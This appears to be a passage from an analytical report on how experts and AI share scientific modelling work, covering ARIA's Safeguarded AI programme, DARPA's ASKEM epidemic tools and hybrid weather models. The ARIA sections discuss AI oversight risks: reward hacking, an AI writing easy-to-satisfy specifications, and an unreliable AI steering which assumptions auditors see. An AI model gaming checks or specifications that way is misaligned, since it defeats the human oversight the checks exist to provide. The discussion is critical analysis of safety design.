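Reading a pipe's diameter off a drawing is clearly a job for the AI. Data cleaning is less clearly so, because an AI can only judge a figure implausible by comparing it with some model. If that model leaves out infection from dead bodies, a cluster of Ebola cases after a funeral may look like a reporting error, and the AI would then delete the evidence that the model is wrong.

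An AI that conjectures models from data alone is doing the expert's entire job. The early case counts in the vaccination example fit the SIR and SEIR models equally well, so an AI given only those counts has no basis for choosing between them. Dalrymple's wording allows for this, since the AI may return a probability distribution over models instead of a single model. This is close to Bengio's proposal, and it gives the auditors several models to read instead of one.

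Dalrymple aimed this work at levels 2 to 4 of the ranking in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. At level 2, people test a machine that generates models but don't read every model in full, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement that teams of people audit the models. The programme therefore allowed from the start for AI to choose some of the abstractions.

### Applications that had to be "known in principle"

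Dalrymple wanted the first applications to come from fields where the science is settled. Ideally, the main difficulty would be that "there's just a lot of moving parts". It could not be that scientists lack a shared understanding of the phenomenon or cannot measure it in enough detail. He also excluded systems in which tiny differences in the starting state make predictions unreliable, and he required an existing method for handling large cases to compare the new models and controllers with.

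An electricity grid fits these criteria well because engineers agree on what each transformer does, and the difficulty is that a grid has so many. A new disease does not fit in its first weeks, when nobody knows whether it has a latent stage. The effect of a persuasive AI on its users does not fit either, because there is no agreed theory of it. Some of Dalrymple's own candidates also look doubtful, including weather prediction, which is highly sensitive to starting conditions, and research planning, which depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet.

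These restrictions make sense for a first demonstration. They also mean that much of the abstraction exists before the expert starts working with the AI, because the field has already agreed on what matters. Success under these conditions would be good evidence about formalization and fitting, but weaker evidence about structural errors, which are least likely where the science is settled.

### A hundred interviews about medicine supplies

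ARIA (2024) offered £5.4 million for about ten application teams and planned a second phase worth £8.4 million. Nine teams received funding, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Dalrymple planned for the teams to draft models and specifications by hand because the programme's software did not exist yet.

One team, led by the startup HASH, worked with Oxford on supply chains for medicines. HASH's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains* describes the team's work in 2025. The team held more than 100 in-depth interviews with over 80 professionals at more than 40 companies, built a library of supply chain processes and translated these processes into mathematical models. It also generated artificial data so it could build prototypes without the companies' confidential records.

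One proposed use is an AI that monitors refrigerated shipments, which often have to stay between 2 and 8 °C. The world model would contain the past and forecast conditions at each stage of the journey, the ways to intervene, the product's tolerance for heat and cold, and the replacement stock available. The safety specification would forbid delivering a product that has failed, or that still needs an assessment after getting too warm.

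Another rule is that the AI must never recommend an action that increases the risk of a temperature breach. Whoever formalizes this has to choose the period over which to measure the risk and the baseline to compare it with. A stop in cold storage protects a shipment for the next few hours, but it lengthens the journey and adds a handover where something can go wrong. An AI could formalize the rule for the next few hours or for the whole journey, and both versions would pass a machine's checks.

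HASH's requirements for planning factory capacity contain a wording error. The first requirement is that supply must not fall significantly short of demand. The second reads, "Significant investment is made in increasing supply which is not required." Taken literally, this makes waste compulsory. HASH obviously means the opposite, and anyone who knows what capacity planning is for will correct the sentence without noticing. A literal formalization would reproduce the error and so fail to capture what HASH intended.

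The team needed so many interviews because much of the knowledge exists only in people's heads. Planners know how they weigh one risk against another and when they can bend a rule, but their companies' systems rarely record this. So supply chains may be "known in principle" and still take a long time to model. HASH also names access to usable data as the most consistent obstacle, although Dalrymple's criteria were supposed to avoid fields that are hard to measure.

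HASH gives the number of interviews but not the hours spent on the models, so the effort per model is unclear. Even an AI that formalized everything instantly would have had to wait for the interviews. It could perhaps conduct the interviews too, but the 80 professionals would still have to spend the same time answering.

The interviews also showed that users often repeat an AI's analysis by hand when they can't trace the reasoning behind its recommendation, even if the AI rarely makes mistakes. This adds to the experts' workload, which the AI was meant to reduce.

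By the end of 2025 HASH had models and a list of promising uses, but the planned pilots with large companies had not started. It expects most companies to begin by joining up their data and documenting how they make decisions, and to automate decisions last, once experts have validated a world model. HASH has a commercial interest in this approach because it is building software for it, though its account of the obstacles is fairly candid.

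### Why ARIA dropped the machine-learning award

ARIA had reserved £18 million for a single non-profit organisation to develop the AI side of the programme, including the modelling assistants. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the call for full proposals, set a deadline of 1 October and promised decisions in November. ARIA then cancelled the award and moved the money to the modelling and verification tools. Dalrymple explained the cancellation in an interview published on 28 November, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every frontier model of the past year had exceeded Dalrymple's expectations, and many of the abilities the programme needed now seemed likely to arrive soon "by default". Dalrymple had already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win.

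For translation and fitting, this was a reasonable bet. General-purpose AI was improving so quickly that a specialized model might have been out of date before its makers finished it. But the evidence Dalrymple cited came from METR, which measures the length of the software tasks AI can complete. An AI can get better at long tasks without getting better at detecting that "10 days" has several meanings. ARIA had asked applicants to propose a measure of success for world modelling, test off-the-shelf AI on it and predict how far general progress would raise the score. The results would have shown whether faithfulness also improves as general-purpose AI does. By cancelling the award, ARIA lost the organisation that would have tracked this.

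ARIA also gave up control over which models serve as assistants. Under the original plan, an organisation with strict security would have trained them for a defined job. The programme now builds tools for whatever models AI companies release, and those get more capable every few months. ARIA can no longer limit the assistants to "at or below human level", so the arrangement's safety depends more on the checks.

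Dalrymple hopes that AI companies will use the tools in training. An AI can learn to pass a set of software tests without solving the problem, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Reward hacking is much harder when the AI has to prove that its code works in every case. But if the AI also writes the specification, it can earn the reward by choosing one that is easy to satisfy.

In 2026 ARIA cancelled the second phase of the physical applications as well, and let the existing teams finish their projects. The programme's main page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, gives the speed of AI progress as the reason and names cybersecurity as the new focus. Dalrymple had argued in the interview that results come faster in information technology. Formalizing is also easier there, because a program, unlike a planner's judgement, is already a formal object. But the change means ARIA will learn less about whether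 experts and AI can model grids and supply chains, where choosing the abstraction is a bigger part of the work.

### From authors to auditors

Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director and published a new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. Ammann expects AI agents to write so many proofs and so much software that people cannot follow most of the work. People will still have to understand the *trust base*, which is the definitions, assumptions and software that must be right for a proof to mean anything. As proof search scales up, Ammann writes, the trust base concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them. If all goes well, a small team of people will be able to steer and audit a much larger number of agents.

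ARIA is funding several kinds of tools to make this possible. *Authoring* tools let people and AI develop a model together and switch between informal descriptions, diagrams and formal text. *Elicitation* tools help people express what they know or want, including knowledge they have never put into words or that is spread across several people. Such a tool might prompt the epidemiologist to describe what happens between catching the disease and becoming infectious. *Auditing* tools reveal edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. CatColab, the Topos Institute's shared environment for building conceptual models, is on Ammann's reading list and gives some idea of what these tools could look like.

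In principle, this keeps the original division of labour, since people still help to write the models and specifications, but they may not have time to review everything the AIs write. Suppose, for illustration, that a fleet of AIs writes 10,000 formal statements in the time the team needs to read 1,000. A tool then has to choose which 1,000 the team reads. If these contain 80% of the errors and the reviewers catch 90% of the errors they see, they catch 72% of all errors and miss 28%. Reading all 10,000 equally well would miss only 10%, but it would take ten times as long. The team's success therefore depends on how well the tool chooses, and the tool is probably also an AI.

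Auditors are also less able than authors to notice what a model lacks. An epidemiologist who describes a disease from the beginning will probably mention its latent stage. The same person, shown a finished SIR model with correct equations, may check the equations and approve them without noticing that this stage is missing. Elicitation starts from the expert's knowledge instead of a draft, so it preserves the original idea better than the other planned tools. Judging by HASH's interviews, it also uses the most expert time.

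Ammann's plans for scientific modelling point further towards auditing. The 2026 thesis mentions epidemiology, ecology and macroeconomics as possible fields, and the last two would hardly have counted as "known in principle". Ammann acknowledges that causal structure in these fields is uncertain, and suggests that verification may have to aim at consistency instead of correctness. Consistency is valuable in a large model with many contributors, but the epidemic models that disagreed about the vaccination target were all internally consistent. Checking consistency would therefore guarantee mechanical validity and leave faithfulness and structure to the experts.

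The programme assumes that AI agents can do much of the work without anyone trusting them blindly. Ammann adds that how much they can help "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are". ARIA therefore plans to keep checking whether alignment methods still work as AI improves, and whether it should assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable until 2030. This qualifies the original argument, which held that a harmless assistant would come before anyone needed to trust a powerful one. A proof checker can reject an unreliable AI's bad proofs, but it doesn't protect people when such an AI chooses which assumptions they see.

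### Tools and models since May 2026

The programme has since published working tools and small example models. In August 2026 the ARIA SgAI Notebook (2026), the programme's public blog, presented alifib, an experimental proof assistant for both people and AI agents. A small program checks every step, so the check doesn't depend on how capable or erratic the AI proposing the steps is. One example rule turns the letters "ab" into "ba" wherever they occur. If someone had meant to turn "ba" into "ab" and typed the rule backwards, alifib would still accept every use of it as correct.

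A post from September 2026 comes closer to real world models. It uses *Petri nets*, diagrams in which tokens stand for things such as trucks or units of stock, and events move, create or remove the tokens. In one example from the ARIA SgAI Notebook, a supplier keeps a customer's tank of liquid nitrogen filled. The customer draws from the tank, and some nitrogen boils off because heat leaks in. Under one ordering rule, the supplier sends 12 units after every 8 the customer draws. Suppose 15 units remain, no tanker is on its way, and the count of units drawn toward the next order is zero. If the customer then draws 7 units while 8 boil off, the tank is empty. The customer can never draw the eighth unit needed to trigger the next order, so the supplier never sends it.

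A computer can find this deadlock by listing every state the model can reach. A person who forgot about boil-off would see nothing wrong with the rule, since every 8 units drawn bring 12 back. In a later version of the model, boil-off averages 0.16 units per hour. A customer who draws d units per hour then receives 1.5d on average but needs d + 0.16, so under this rule the tank eventually runs dry if d is less than 0.32. The division of labour works as intended in this small example, because someone who knows about liquid gases puts boil-off into the model and the computer finds a consequence that a reviewer could easily miss.

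The same example contains a hidden assumption about time, much like the constant recovery rate in the SIR model. An early version gives tankers an average journey of 6 hours but lets them arrive at a constant rate, so about 15% of them would arrive within the first hour. A later version uses a more realistic distribution and lets the gas level and pressure vary continuously, so it has infinitely many states and a computer can't list them all. The programme can simulate this version, but extending formal guarantees to such models is an open research problem.

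Petrinaut, HASH's software for building these nets, includes an AI that helps users describe their field. HASH says the AI ensures that relevant information isn't missed or misrepresented. If that's true, it would solve much of the faithfulness problem, but testing it would require comparing finished nets with what experts meant. Other teams are working on the surrounding infrastructure. Ink & Switch's *Introducing GAIOS* describes a shared platform with version control where the programme's modelling tools can work together. In a funding request, Ink & Switch wrote that the programme would probably not achieve all of its goals.

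The cybersecurity work is at an earlier stage. After its first call closed in July 2026, ARIA said it would announce the winners in the coming months and began accepting further proposals on a rolling basis. Teams in the new round will use AI to build critical software with machine-checked proofs, working in eight-week cycles, and must state the threats and assumptions that each proof covers. A separate team will then try to break into the finished systems, and these attempts may reveal assumptions that both the builders and their AI missed.

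## Epidemic models built by experts with DARPA's extraction tools

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, began a programme in 2022 that divided modelling between experts and software in much the same way, though for reasons unrelated to AI safety. The call for proposals, *Automating Scientific Knowledge Extraction and Modeling (ASKEM)* (2021), starts with the early COVID-19 pandemic, when officials asked modellers what would happen and what to do. Before they could answer, modellers had to change old code, then test and validate it. This took weeks even in the best cases, while knowledge of how the virus spread kept changing. DARPA therefore paid for software to extract equations from papers and code, assemble them into models, fit the models to data and simulate them. It did not aim for full automation, because in its view modelling "requires humans in the loop at every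 stage".

Nobody expected ASKEM's software to deceive people deliberately, so the programme tests the division of labour only with accidental errors. DARPA (2022) planned it for 42 months, with epidemics as the main subject and space weather as the second. One of the teams included the Topos Institute, which also develops CatColab. The call also asked for software that would give some help with abstraction by detecting missing components in a model and recommending candidates to fill the gap.

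Experts were to use all of this through Terarium, a workbench built by the company Uncharted Software. DARPA ASKEM's *Integrated HMI System* and DARPA ASKEM's *Scientific Modeling Workflows* describe it as a canvas on which users connect papers, datasets and models to a series of operations. A model's route through it looks roughly like this:

| Step | What the software does | What the user still has to do |
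|---|---|---|
| Extract | Finds equations, parameter values and intervention policies in a PDF | Choose the paper and compare the result with it |
| Edit | Writes code that adds, removes or renames groups and transitions | Say what should change |
| Stratify | Splits the model by age group or place | Choose the groups and how much they mix |
| Configure and validate | Reads starting values from a document or dataset, and tests the model's output against constraints | State the constraints and the uncertainty |
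| Calibrate | Fits the parameters of one model, or of several together | Choose the data and the period |
| Compare interventions | Simulates and ranks policies, or searches for the best settings | Define the policies and the goal |

### From printed equations to a Petri net

MIRA is ASKEM's tool for turning equations into a structured model. *Literature-based extraction of compartmental epidemiology models with MIRA* (Mohbe, Nanglo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the current version works. When an epidemiologist uploads a paper containing the three SIR equations, one program isolates the equations in the PDF and a language model rewrites them as code for symbolic mathematics. The pipeline runs the code and returns any error message to the language model, which corrects the code. This check only catches errors that stop the code from running, so it usually misses a wrong letter in an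 equation. The language model then links each variable to a term in a medical vocabulary, so that susceptible people are identified the same way even if two papers use different letters for them.

Next, an algorithm looks for terms that cancel. In the SIR equations, −βSI in the first line cancels βSI in the second, so people who leave S must enter I. MIRA records this as a "controlled conversion" from S to I, controlled because the rate also depends on how many people are already infected. The terms −γI and γI also cancel and become a "natural conversion" from I to R. A term that doesn't cancel becomes "production" or "degradation", meaning that people enter or leave the model.

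One misread letter can therefore change the structure of the model. If character recognition reads the γ in the third equation as a y, the last two terms no longer cancel, so infected people disappear at one rate and recovered people appear at another. The model still runs. An epidemiologist could easily miss the y in a page of code, but would probably notice a diagram in which nothing connects I to R.

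MIRA can export the model as a Petri net, a diagram like the one in ARIA's nitrogen example. The SIR net has three places, S, I and R, and one token for each person. An infection takes one token from S and one from I and puts two into I. A recovery moves one token from I to R. Each event has a rate. In a town of 1,000 people, if 10 are infected, 990 are susceptible, β is 0.3 per day and γ is 0.1 per day, infections happen at 2.97 per day and recoveries at 1 per day, so the number of infected people grows by about 2 per day. *Petri nets in epidemiology* (2022) explains that a net and its rates define exactly one system of differential equations. The expert can therefore check the diagram and the computer can solve the equations without anyone having to translate between them again.

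To add a latent stage, the expert inserts a place E between S and I. An infection now puts one token back into I and one into E, and a new event moves tokens from E to I. Libkind, Baas and colleagues (2022), in *An algebraic framework for structured epidemic modelling*, argue that modelling software should make this kind of structure visible. Their example is a comparison of COVID-19 models from April 2020 by a research institute in Washington State, which summarized the models in words and compared their forecasts. Such a comparison can't show precisely how the models' assumptions differ. The picture also leaves out assumptions about rates, so it looks the same whether people recover at a constant rate or after exactly 10 days.

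### Age groups, contacts and three slips

DARPA tested the early tools in January 2023. *Evaluation Scenario 1* contains the tasks, with worked answers in code. DARPA and MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, set the tasks, and the programme's own developers evidently wrote the answers. The first task was to split an SIR model with an R0 of 5 and an average infectious period of 14 days into three age groups.

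The developers wrote one small net for the disease and another for the age groups, and the software combined them. The combined net has 9 places and 12 events for three age groups, and 48 places and 272 events for the 16 age groups in the Belgian data. An expert can check the two small nets and the rule that combines them instead of reading all 272 events.

The table of contacts between age groups still needs an expert's judgement. In the first version, everybody mixed equally and every entry was one third. The evaluators then asked for a version in which people prefer their own age group, and they left the numbers to the developers, who chose 0.4 within a group and 0.05 to 0.15 between groups. In this model, R0 is 5 times the largest eigenvalue of the contact table, which measures overall mixing. The eigenvalue is 1 for the first table and about 0.61 for the second, so R0 fell from 5 to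 about 3. The comparison was supposed to change only who meets whom, but it also reduced how much people meet, and the software gave no warning.

Another task was to simulate social distancing "at work and other locations, but not at home". The contact data came in separate files for home, work, school and "other locations". The developers halved school contacts too. The evaluators may have meant this, but someone who read "other locations" as the name of the file would not have changed school contacts. Elsewhere, the main curve for halved contacts uses the table with equal mixing, but the code for the uncertainty around it uses the table in which people prefer their own age group. The tables are the same size, so the code runs with either.

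The largest problem concerned units. The developers used the Belgian survey data without rescaling them and warned that a real study would have to match the data's units to β. *Driving Epidemic Models with AI Agents* (Gozzi, Cattuto and Vespignani, 2026) uses a newer tool with a similar table for Italy, and that table has a largest eigenvalue of about 13.9. With a table like that, a β chosen to give an R0 of 5 would give an R0 of about 70.

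These answers were exercises for trying out software, so nobody relied on them. But they suggest that human formalizers make many of the errors people worry about in AI, and that the fair standard for an AI is the human error rate, which is well above zero.

Terarium's validation step could catch some errors of this kind. An expert who requires the total population to stay constant would expose the misread γ, provided the two letters had different values. The population also stays constant in a model with an R0 of 3 or 70, so the expert would need a different constraint to catch those errors.

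Calibration went more smoothly. In *Evaluation Scenario 3*, the software recovered an infection rate of 0.5 and a recovery rate of 0.25, correct to five decimal places. The data evidently came from the same model that the software then fitted, so the model's structure was already correct. This makes the scenario a good test of parameter fitting, but it can't reveal structural errors. The developers then moved on to real American data from the summer of 2021, for which nobody knows the true structure.

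Other tasks left gaps on purpose. In SciML's *Scenario 1*, which compares three vaccination models, the modellers had to choose "reasonable values" for any starting numbers missing from the source paper. The worked answer starts with 99,500 people exposed and one infected, in a population of 10 million. An epidemiologist would probably question these values, because they mean that 99,500 people have caught the disease but only one is infectious.

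### How often extraction goes wrong

Mohbe and colleagues measured extraction errors more carefully. They wrote out the correct equations for 12 published epidemic models by hand, then compared four automatic extraction methods against them. Their score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines the overlap in groups (such as susceptible or infected), the overlap in mathematical terms, and the similarity of whole expressions.

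The best method, which first converts the PDF into a web page, scored 0.95 on average. It found every group in all 12 papers and matched about 92% of terms. It got a perfect score on six papers, and its lowest score was 0.77. The other methods averaged between 0.68 and 0.84. One of them produced no usable model for two papers, and its average excludes those two. Greek letters and subscripts, which are common in the field, caused many of the errors in one method. Mohbe and colleagues have not yet analysed why the methods differ.

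A perfect score does not show that the extracted model is correct or complete. The comparison of terms, which has the largest weight, ignores numerical coefficients, so a lost factor of 2 would not lower that part of the score. The pipeline also extracts the symbols for parameters without their values. It is meant to reproduce the paper, including anything the paper's authors forgot. Mohbe and colleagues note that key assumptions often can't be read off the equations.

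They then ran the pipeline on 1,075 papers and obtained models from 559 of them. Language-model fees were about $0.002 per paper, or roughly two dollars in total. If an expert needed 20 minutes to compare each model with its source, checking all 559 would take about 186 hours, more than four working weeks, and would account for nearly all of the cost. If half of the models contained some deviation, as in the small test, most of that time would be well spent.

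Uncharted's developers saw this difficulty too. Pascale Proulx, the company's managing partner, said a key challenge was presenting an extracted model so that researchers could understand it and confirm its accuracy.

### Days instead of weeks

In December 2025 the journal *Science* reported that models could be built with such tools in days instead of weeks. Uncharted's post about the coverage, Crouch's *Terarium Highlighted in Science* (2025), quotes the journal's description of Terarium but gives no timings, number of modellers or control group. DARPA had already used the figure of "weeks" in its 2021 call, before the software existed. An earlier post, Crouch's *AI and LLM-Assisted Scientific Modeling in Terarium* (2024), repeats that extending a complex model takes "weeks at best", also without data. The claim may well be roughly right, because finding and recoding equations is slow work,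 but without a control group it is only an estimate of the time saved.

DARPA planned to have an independent team extract equations and recode models by hand, as a baseline for the programme's teams doing the same tasks with their tools. After 18 months, the evaluators would compare complete modelling tasks with and without the workbench. They would also check whether the workbench's COVID-19 forecasts for one to four weeks ahead beat the combined forecast of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The first comparison would favour the tools, because people who built a tool will use it faster than an epidemiologist who is new to it. The second could have separated the tools' effect from the users' familiarity with them, if the same kind of modeller worked in both groups. The worked answers from January 2023 contain no timings.

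The intended users also changed. DARPA had expected domain experts and trainees such as graduate students, but Terarium's documentation tells users that they "don't need to be experts", and Crouch describes a platform for everyone from graduate students to decision-makers, with suggested settings for novices. Opening the platform to novices could greatly increase the number of models without adding anyone who can judge them. A novice who accepts the suggested settings also lets the software choose part of the abstraction.

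### After Terarium

Terarium's public code has been read-only since 7 April 2025, about two and a half years after DARPA announced the teams. According to DARPA ASKEM's *Terarium*, anyone may still run it on their own computer under an open licence, with a key for OpenAI's models. MIRA is more active. Mohbe and colleagues have put the 559 models online and plan to let AI agents query them directly. They also plan to connect the models to simulators, so that nobody has to reimplement them by hand.

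Agents can already do much of what Terarium's users did by clicking. Gozzi and colleagues wrote an interface that lets an agent operate Epydemix, an existing library for epidemic models. The agent looks up the available models, writes a short description of the scenario, has it validated, runs it and reads a summary of the results. A register lists each parameter's units and permitted range, and no scenario runs until its description passes validation. This guards against some of the unit errors that Isabelle's plain numbers allow. Validation would presumably still accept an infectious period of 7 days where the expert meant 10, since both are ordinary values.

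In the main example, the agent compared vaccination strategies for a new virus in Italy. It took just under 10 minutes and cost $2.98 on average, compared with about 14 minutes and $4.89 for an agent that used the library without the new interface. Gozzi and colleagues also ran 50 sessions on five other tasks. The interface saved money on four of them, though not always by a clear margin. On the fifth it cost 1.8 times as much because it kept a separate, reproducible record of each of 18 simulations. The study compared agents only with other agents, not with epidemiologists doing the same tasks. It measured time and cost but not correctness, and Gozzi and colleagues say the field still needs a shared benchmark for that.

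The human contribution here is easy to overlook because it came before the agent started. The prompt told the agent to calculate the transmission rate from R0 and the Italian contact table, and not to use a preset value. Multiplying R0 by the recovery rate, as in a simple SIR model, gives a transmission rate of 0.5 per day, which with the Italian contacts would imply an R0 of about 35 instead of 2.5. The same error was a risk in the Belgian exercise, and here an expert had written an instruction to prevent it. The interface's manual also contained a list of known failures and a guide for turning descriptions of diseases into model structures, which Gozzi and colleagues consider the hardest step. Writing such advice once and reusing it saves a lot of expert time, but all the runs can then share the manual's mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

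The prompt deliberately left some quantities vague, and the agent filled them in differently in each run. In the published run, it took "rapid" vaccination to mean 1% of people per day, which in Italy is nearly 600,000 people on the first day. It assumed half that rate for the strategy that combined vaccination with fewer contacts at school and work. The agent concluded that vaccination speed matters most and advised investing in it first. It noted that this conclusion depended on the assumed rates, which it had chosen itself. A health ministry would first want to know whether it could vaccinate 600,000 people a day.

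The agent resolved one ambiguity correctly. The prompt described a vaccine that "reduces transmission" by about 85%, which could mean that vaccinated people are less likely to catch the virus or less likely to pass it on. The agent chose the first meaning, and Gozzi and colleagues confirm elsewhere in the paper that they meant reduced susceptibility. Under the second meaning, vaccinated people could catch the virus as easily as anyone else, so the forecast for hospital beds could have been quite different. Users can read the agent's plan before anything runs. The plan states the interpretation in one line but presents it as an exact match for the prompt, so a reviewer would have to know about the second meaning already to question it. In *EpidemIQs* (2025), a slightly older system, one agent designs the model and passes the details to another AI agent, which simulates it.

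## Weather and climate models in which physicists fix the equations and machines fit the rest

In the SIR model, fitting sets only one number, β, and an epidemiologist can read everything else. In many weather and climate models, the machine fits far more. In hybrid models, physicists write down the equations of atmospheric motion, and a neural network learns the effects of what those equations leave out. Fully learned models contain no such equations and learn to forecast entirely from past weather. Comparing the two shows what human-chosen structure adds when the machine only fits. Weather suits this comparison because modellers have decades of data and find out within days whether a forecast was right.

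### How NeuralGCM divides the work

General circulation models calculate how air, heat and moisture move around the globe. Their grid points are usually many kilometres apart, so a single cloud is too small to appear. Modellers therefore add approximate formulas for the average effect of clouds, rain and radiation, and tune them by hand until the model's output resembles past weather.

Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2023), in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*, kept the equations for large-scale motion and replaced the approximate formulas with a neural network. Their model, NeuralGCM, learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that combines observations with a physics model. It makes a forecast in these steps:

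1. An encoder converts the current weather from ERA5 into the model's own vertical layers.
2. A solver calculates how fast wind, temperature, surface pressure and three forms of water are changing because of large-scale motion, gravity and the Earth's rotation.
3. The network takes one vertical column of air at a time, along with the sunlight, sea temperature and sea ice there, and estimates the further changes that smaller processes cause. The same network serves every column on Earth.
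4. The model adds the two sets of changes, moves a short step forward in time and repeats the calculation.
5. A decoder converts the result back into an ordinary weather map.

In symbols, the state of the atmosphere x changes at the rate

dx/dt = F(x) + N(x, s; θ).

F stands for the physicists' equations, N for the network, s for outside conditions such as sea temperature, and θ for the weights that training adjusts.

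Earlier teams had trained the network separately and then inserted it into a finished model, and the combined model could become unstable or drift from a realistic climate. Kochkov and colleagues wrote a solver that lets a computer calculate how a small change in any of the network's weights would alter the forecast days later. They trained the network by running the whole model, comparing its forecasts with ERA5 and adjusting the weights, starting with 6-hour forecasts and eventually extending them to 5 days. The network therefore learns to work with this particular solver and its errors.

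People chose the equations, the quantities the solver tracks, the grid, the network's inputs and the error measures that training reduces. They also restricted the network to one atmospheric column at a time, as modellers do with the hand-written formulas. The network learned how clouds, rain, radiation and small-scale turbulence affect each column, but nobody can tell what it learned by inspecting its weights.

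Fully learned models contain human decisions too. Google DeepMind's GraphCast has 5,417 lines of code, compared with 376,578 for an American physics-based model of the atmosphere, but people still chose its variables, time step and measure of error. These choices can be wrong, just as equations can. The learned climate model ACE2 represents land surface temperature but not soil moisture or snow, so it has no variable through which a dry spring could make the following summer hotter. One comparison, *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory* (2026), summarizes its result in its title.

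### Accuracy with and without the equations

In its first tests, on the weather of 2020, NeuralGCM tied with GraphCast for the most accurate forecasts one to three days ahead. A second version produces an *ensemble*, a set of slightly different runs that give a range of possible outcomes. This version had smaller errors than the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) for almost all variables and lead times.

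Learned ensembles have since done as well without a solver. In 2025, GenCast beat ECMWF's ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 measures (cited in Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026, *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*). *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested learned ensembles on tropical cyclones. For about 90% of 41 storms from 2025, the best one gave the storm's actual position a higher probability than ECMWF's ensemble did. It still tended to underestimate the strongest winds.

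The weak winds may be due more to the data than to the missing equations, since ERA5 itself underestimates cyclones' peak winds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a learned model that was also trained on a dedicated cyclone database. Its track forecasts have a lead of more than a day over those of the best global models, and its intensity forecasts beat those of HAFS, a specialized high-resolution model. WeatherNext Cyclones has run live since June 2025, and the US National Hurricane Center uses its forecasts.

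These results compare learned models with pure physics models, which contain even more human-chosen structure than hybrids. AIMIP, an intercomparison of AI climate models, compares hybrid and fully learned models more directly. Six groups trained eight models on largely the same record, from 1979 to 2014, and simulated the atmosphere up to 2024 using observed sea temperatures. In *AIMIP Phase 1*, Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026) found that the hybrid and fully learned models simulated average climate, the effects of El Niño and day-to-day variability about equally well. Most of the AI models had smaller average errors than a conventional physics-based model. That comparison somewhat favours the AI models, because the errors were measured against ERA5, the dataset they were trained on.

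Hoyer, Kochkov and colleagues (2026) trained a newer version of NeuralGCM directly on rainfall observations in *Neural general circulation models for modeling precipitation*. Yuval (2026) reports in *NeuralGCM harnesses AI to better simulate long-range global precipitation* that this version stays stable for decades and simulates rain better than existing climate models, particularly its daily cycle and extremes.

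Many other hybrids leave the physics model intact and use machine learning to correct its output. Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 studies of extreme weather and found that such corrections brought some of the largest and most consistent gains. In one 2025 study, for example, a network cut the error in wind gust forecasts by 47%. But most of these studies compare a corrected physics forecast with the uncorrected one, so they show that machine learning improves the physics forecast without testing whether physics improves a learned one. The best evidence that it does comes from ECMWF's 2025 competition for forecasts several weeks ahead. A system that corrected both ECMWF's physics model and its learned model came first for all variables and lead times, ahead of the learned model alone.

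NeuralGCM uses equations for large-scale motion and a network for small-scale processes, which may also be the wrong way round. In the studies that Messori and colleagues reviewed, learned models were strongest on large-scale patterns, such as the paths of cyclones, and physics models on local intensity. Large-scale motion, which physicists understand best, is apparently also the easiest part for a machine to learn from data. Some hybrids therefore reverse the roles. One Canadian team steers the large-scale flow in its physics model towards GraphCast's forecast and uses the equations for the detail, which improves on the physics model alone. For the floods in northern China in July 2023, another team ran a regional physics model with a learned forecast at its borders. It gave useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain 8.5 days ahead, compared with 3 days when the forecast at the borders was physics-based.

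### Storms and heat beyond the record

Average accuracy is weak evidence of how a model will perform in conditions missing from its training data, and those conditions matter most for safety. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues created such conditions on purpose in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). A *gray swan* is an event that is physically possible but absent from the training data. They retrained FourCastNet, a fully learned model, after deleting every moment when a tropical cyclone of roughly Category 3 or above was active anywhere, which removed a quarter of the data. For comparison, they trained other copies after deleting a random quarter that contained no such storms. They then tested all the copies on 20 storms in Category 5, the strongest class.

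The pressure at the centre of a cyclone falls as the storm strengthens. The test storms all fell below 970 hectopascals, while the reduced training data contained no tropical pressure below 988. The copies trained without strong storms forecast pressures that barely went below 980. When they started from a storm already stronger than any in their training data, they forecast that it would weaken. The comparison copies did fairly well, so the smaller amount of data was not the cause. All the copies scored about the same on ordinary weather, so the failure would not have shown up in the usual averages.

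Deleting strong storms in only one ocean from the training data did less harm. Copies trained without any from the western Pacific still forecast that storms there would intensify, evidently because they had learned from storms elsewhere. Two learned models also seem to have benefited from data on other regions when forecasting the rain that flooded Dubai in 2024. They forecast it up to eight days ahead, although it was roughly twice the highest amount in the region's training data. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* attributes their success to similar weather in other parts of the world.

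Around a real cyclone, wind and pressure satisfy a known balance, which FourCastNet's forecasts broke within about 200 km of the centre. The copies trained on all the data broke it about as badly and still forecast the storms well, so Sun and colleagues doubt that enforcing the balance would have fixed the forecasts from the copies trained on less. They also warn against assuming that a hybrid such as NeuralGCM would pass their test before anyone has tried it.

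Pure physics models work the same way inside and outside the range of past observations, and they long seemed better at forecasting record-breaking weather. Messori and colleagues describe a global test by Zhang and colleagues on heat, cold and wind records from 2018 and 2020. ECMWF's physics model forecast the records more accurately than three learned models did, although the learned models were mostly more accurate across all days. The learned models also underestimated records by a larger amount when the old record was broken by a wider margin.

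Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, dispute that this shows an inability to extrapolate. A model trained to minimize squared error learns to forecast the average of all plausible outcomes, and even a perfect forecast of that average will be too mild on days that turn out to be extreme. They therefore compared four learned ensembles with ECMWF's ensemble on records from 2022. At two days' lead, the learned ensembles scored 18% to 34% better on heat beyond the old records, and 55% to 62% better on heat far beyond them. The second result rests on only 28 cases, and part of it arises because ECMWF's ensemble predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred. The results for wind were mixed. When they used a different dataset as the truth, three of the four learned ensembles generally lost their lead at the old heat record but mostly regained it further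 beyond it.

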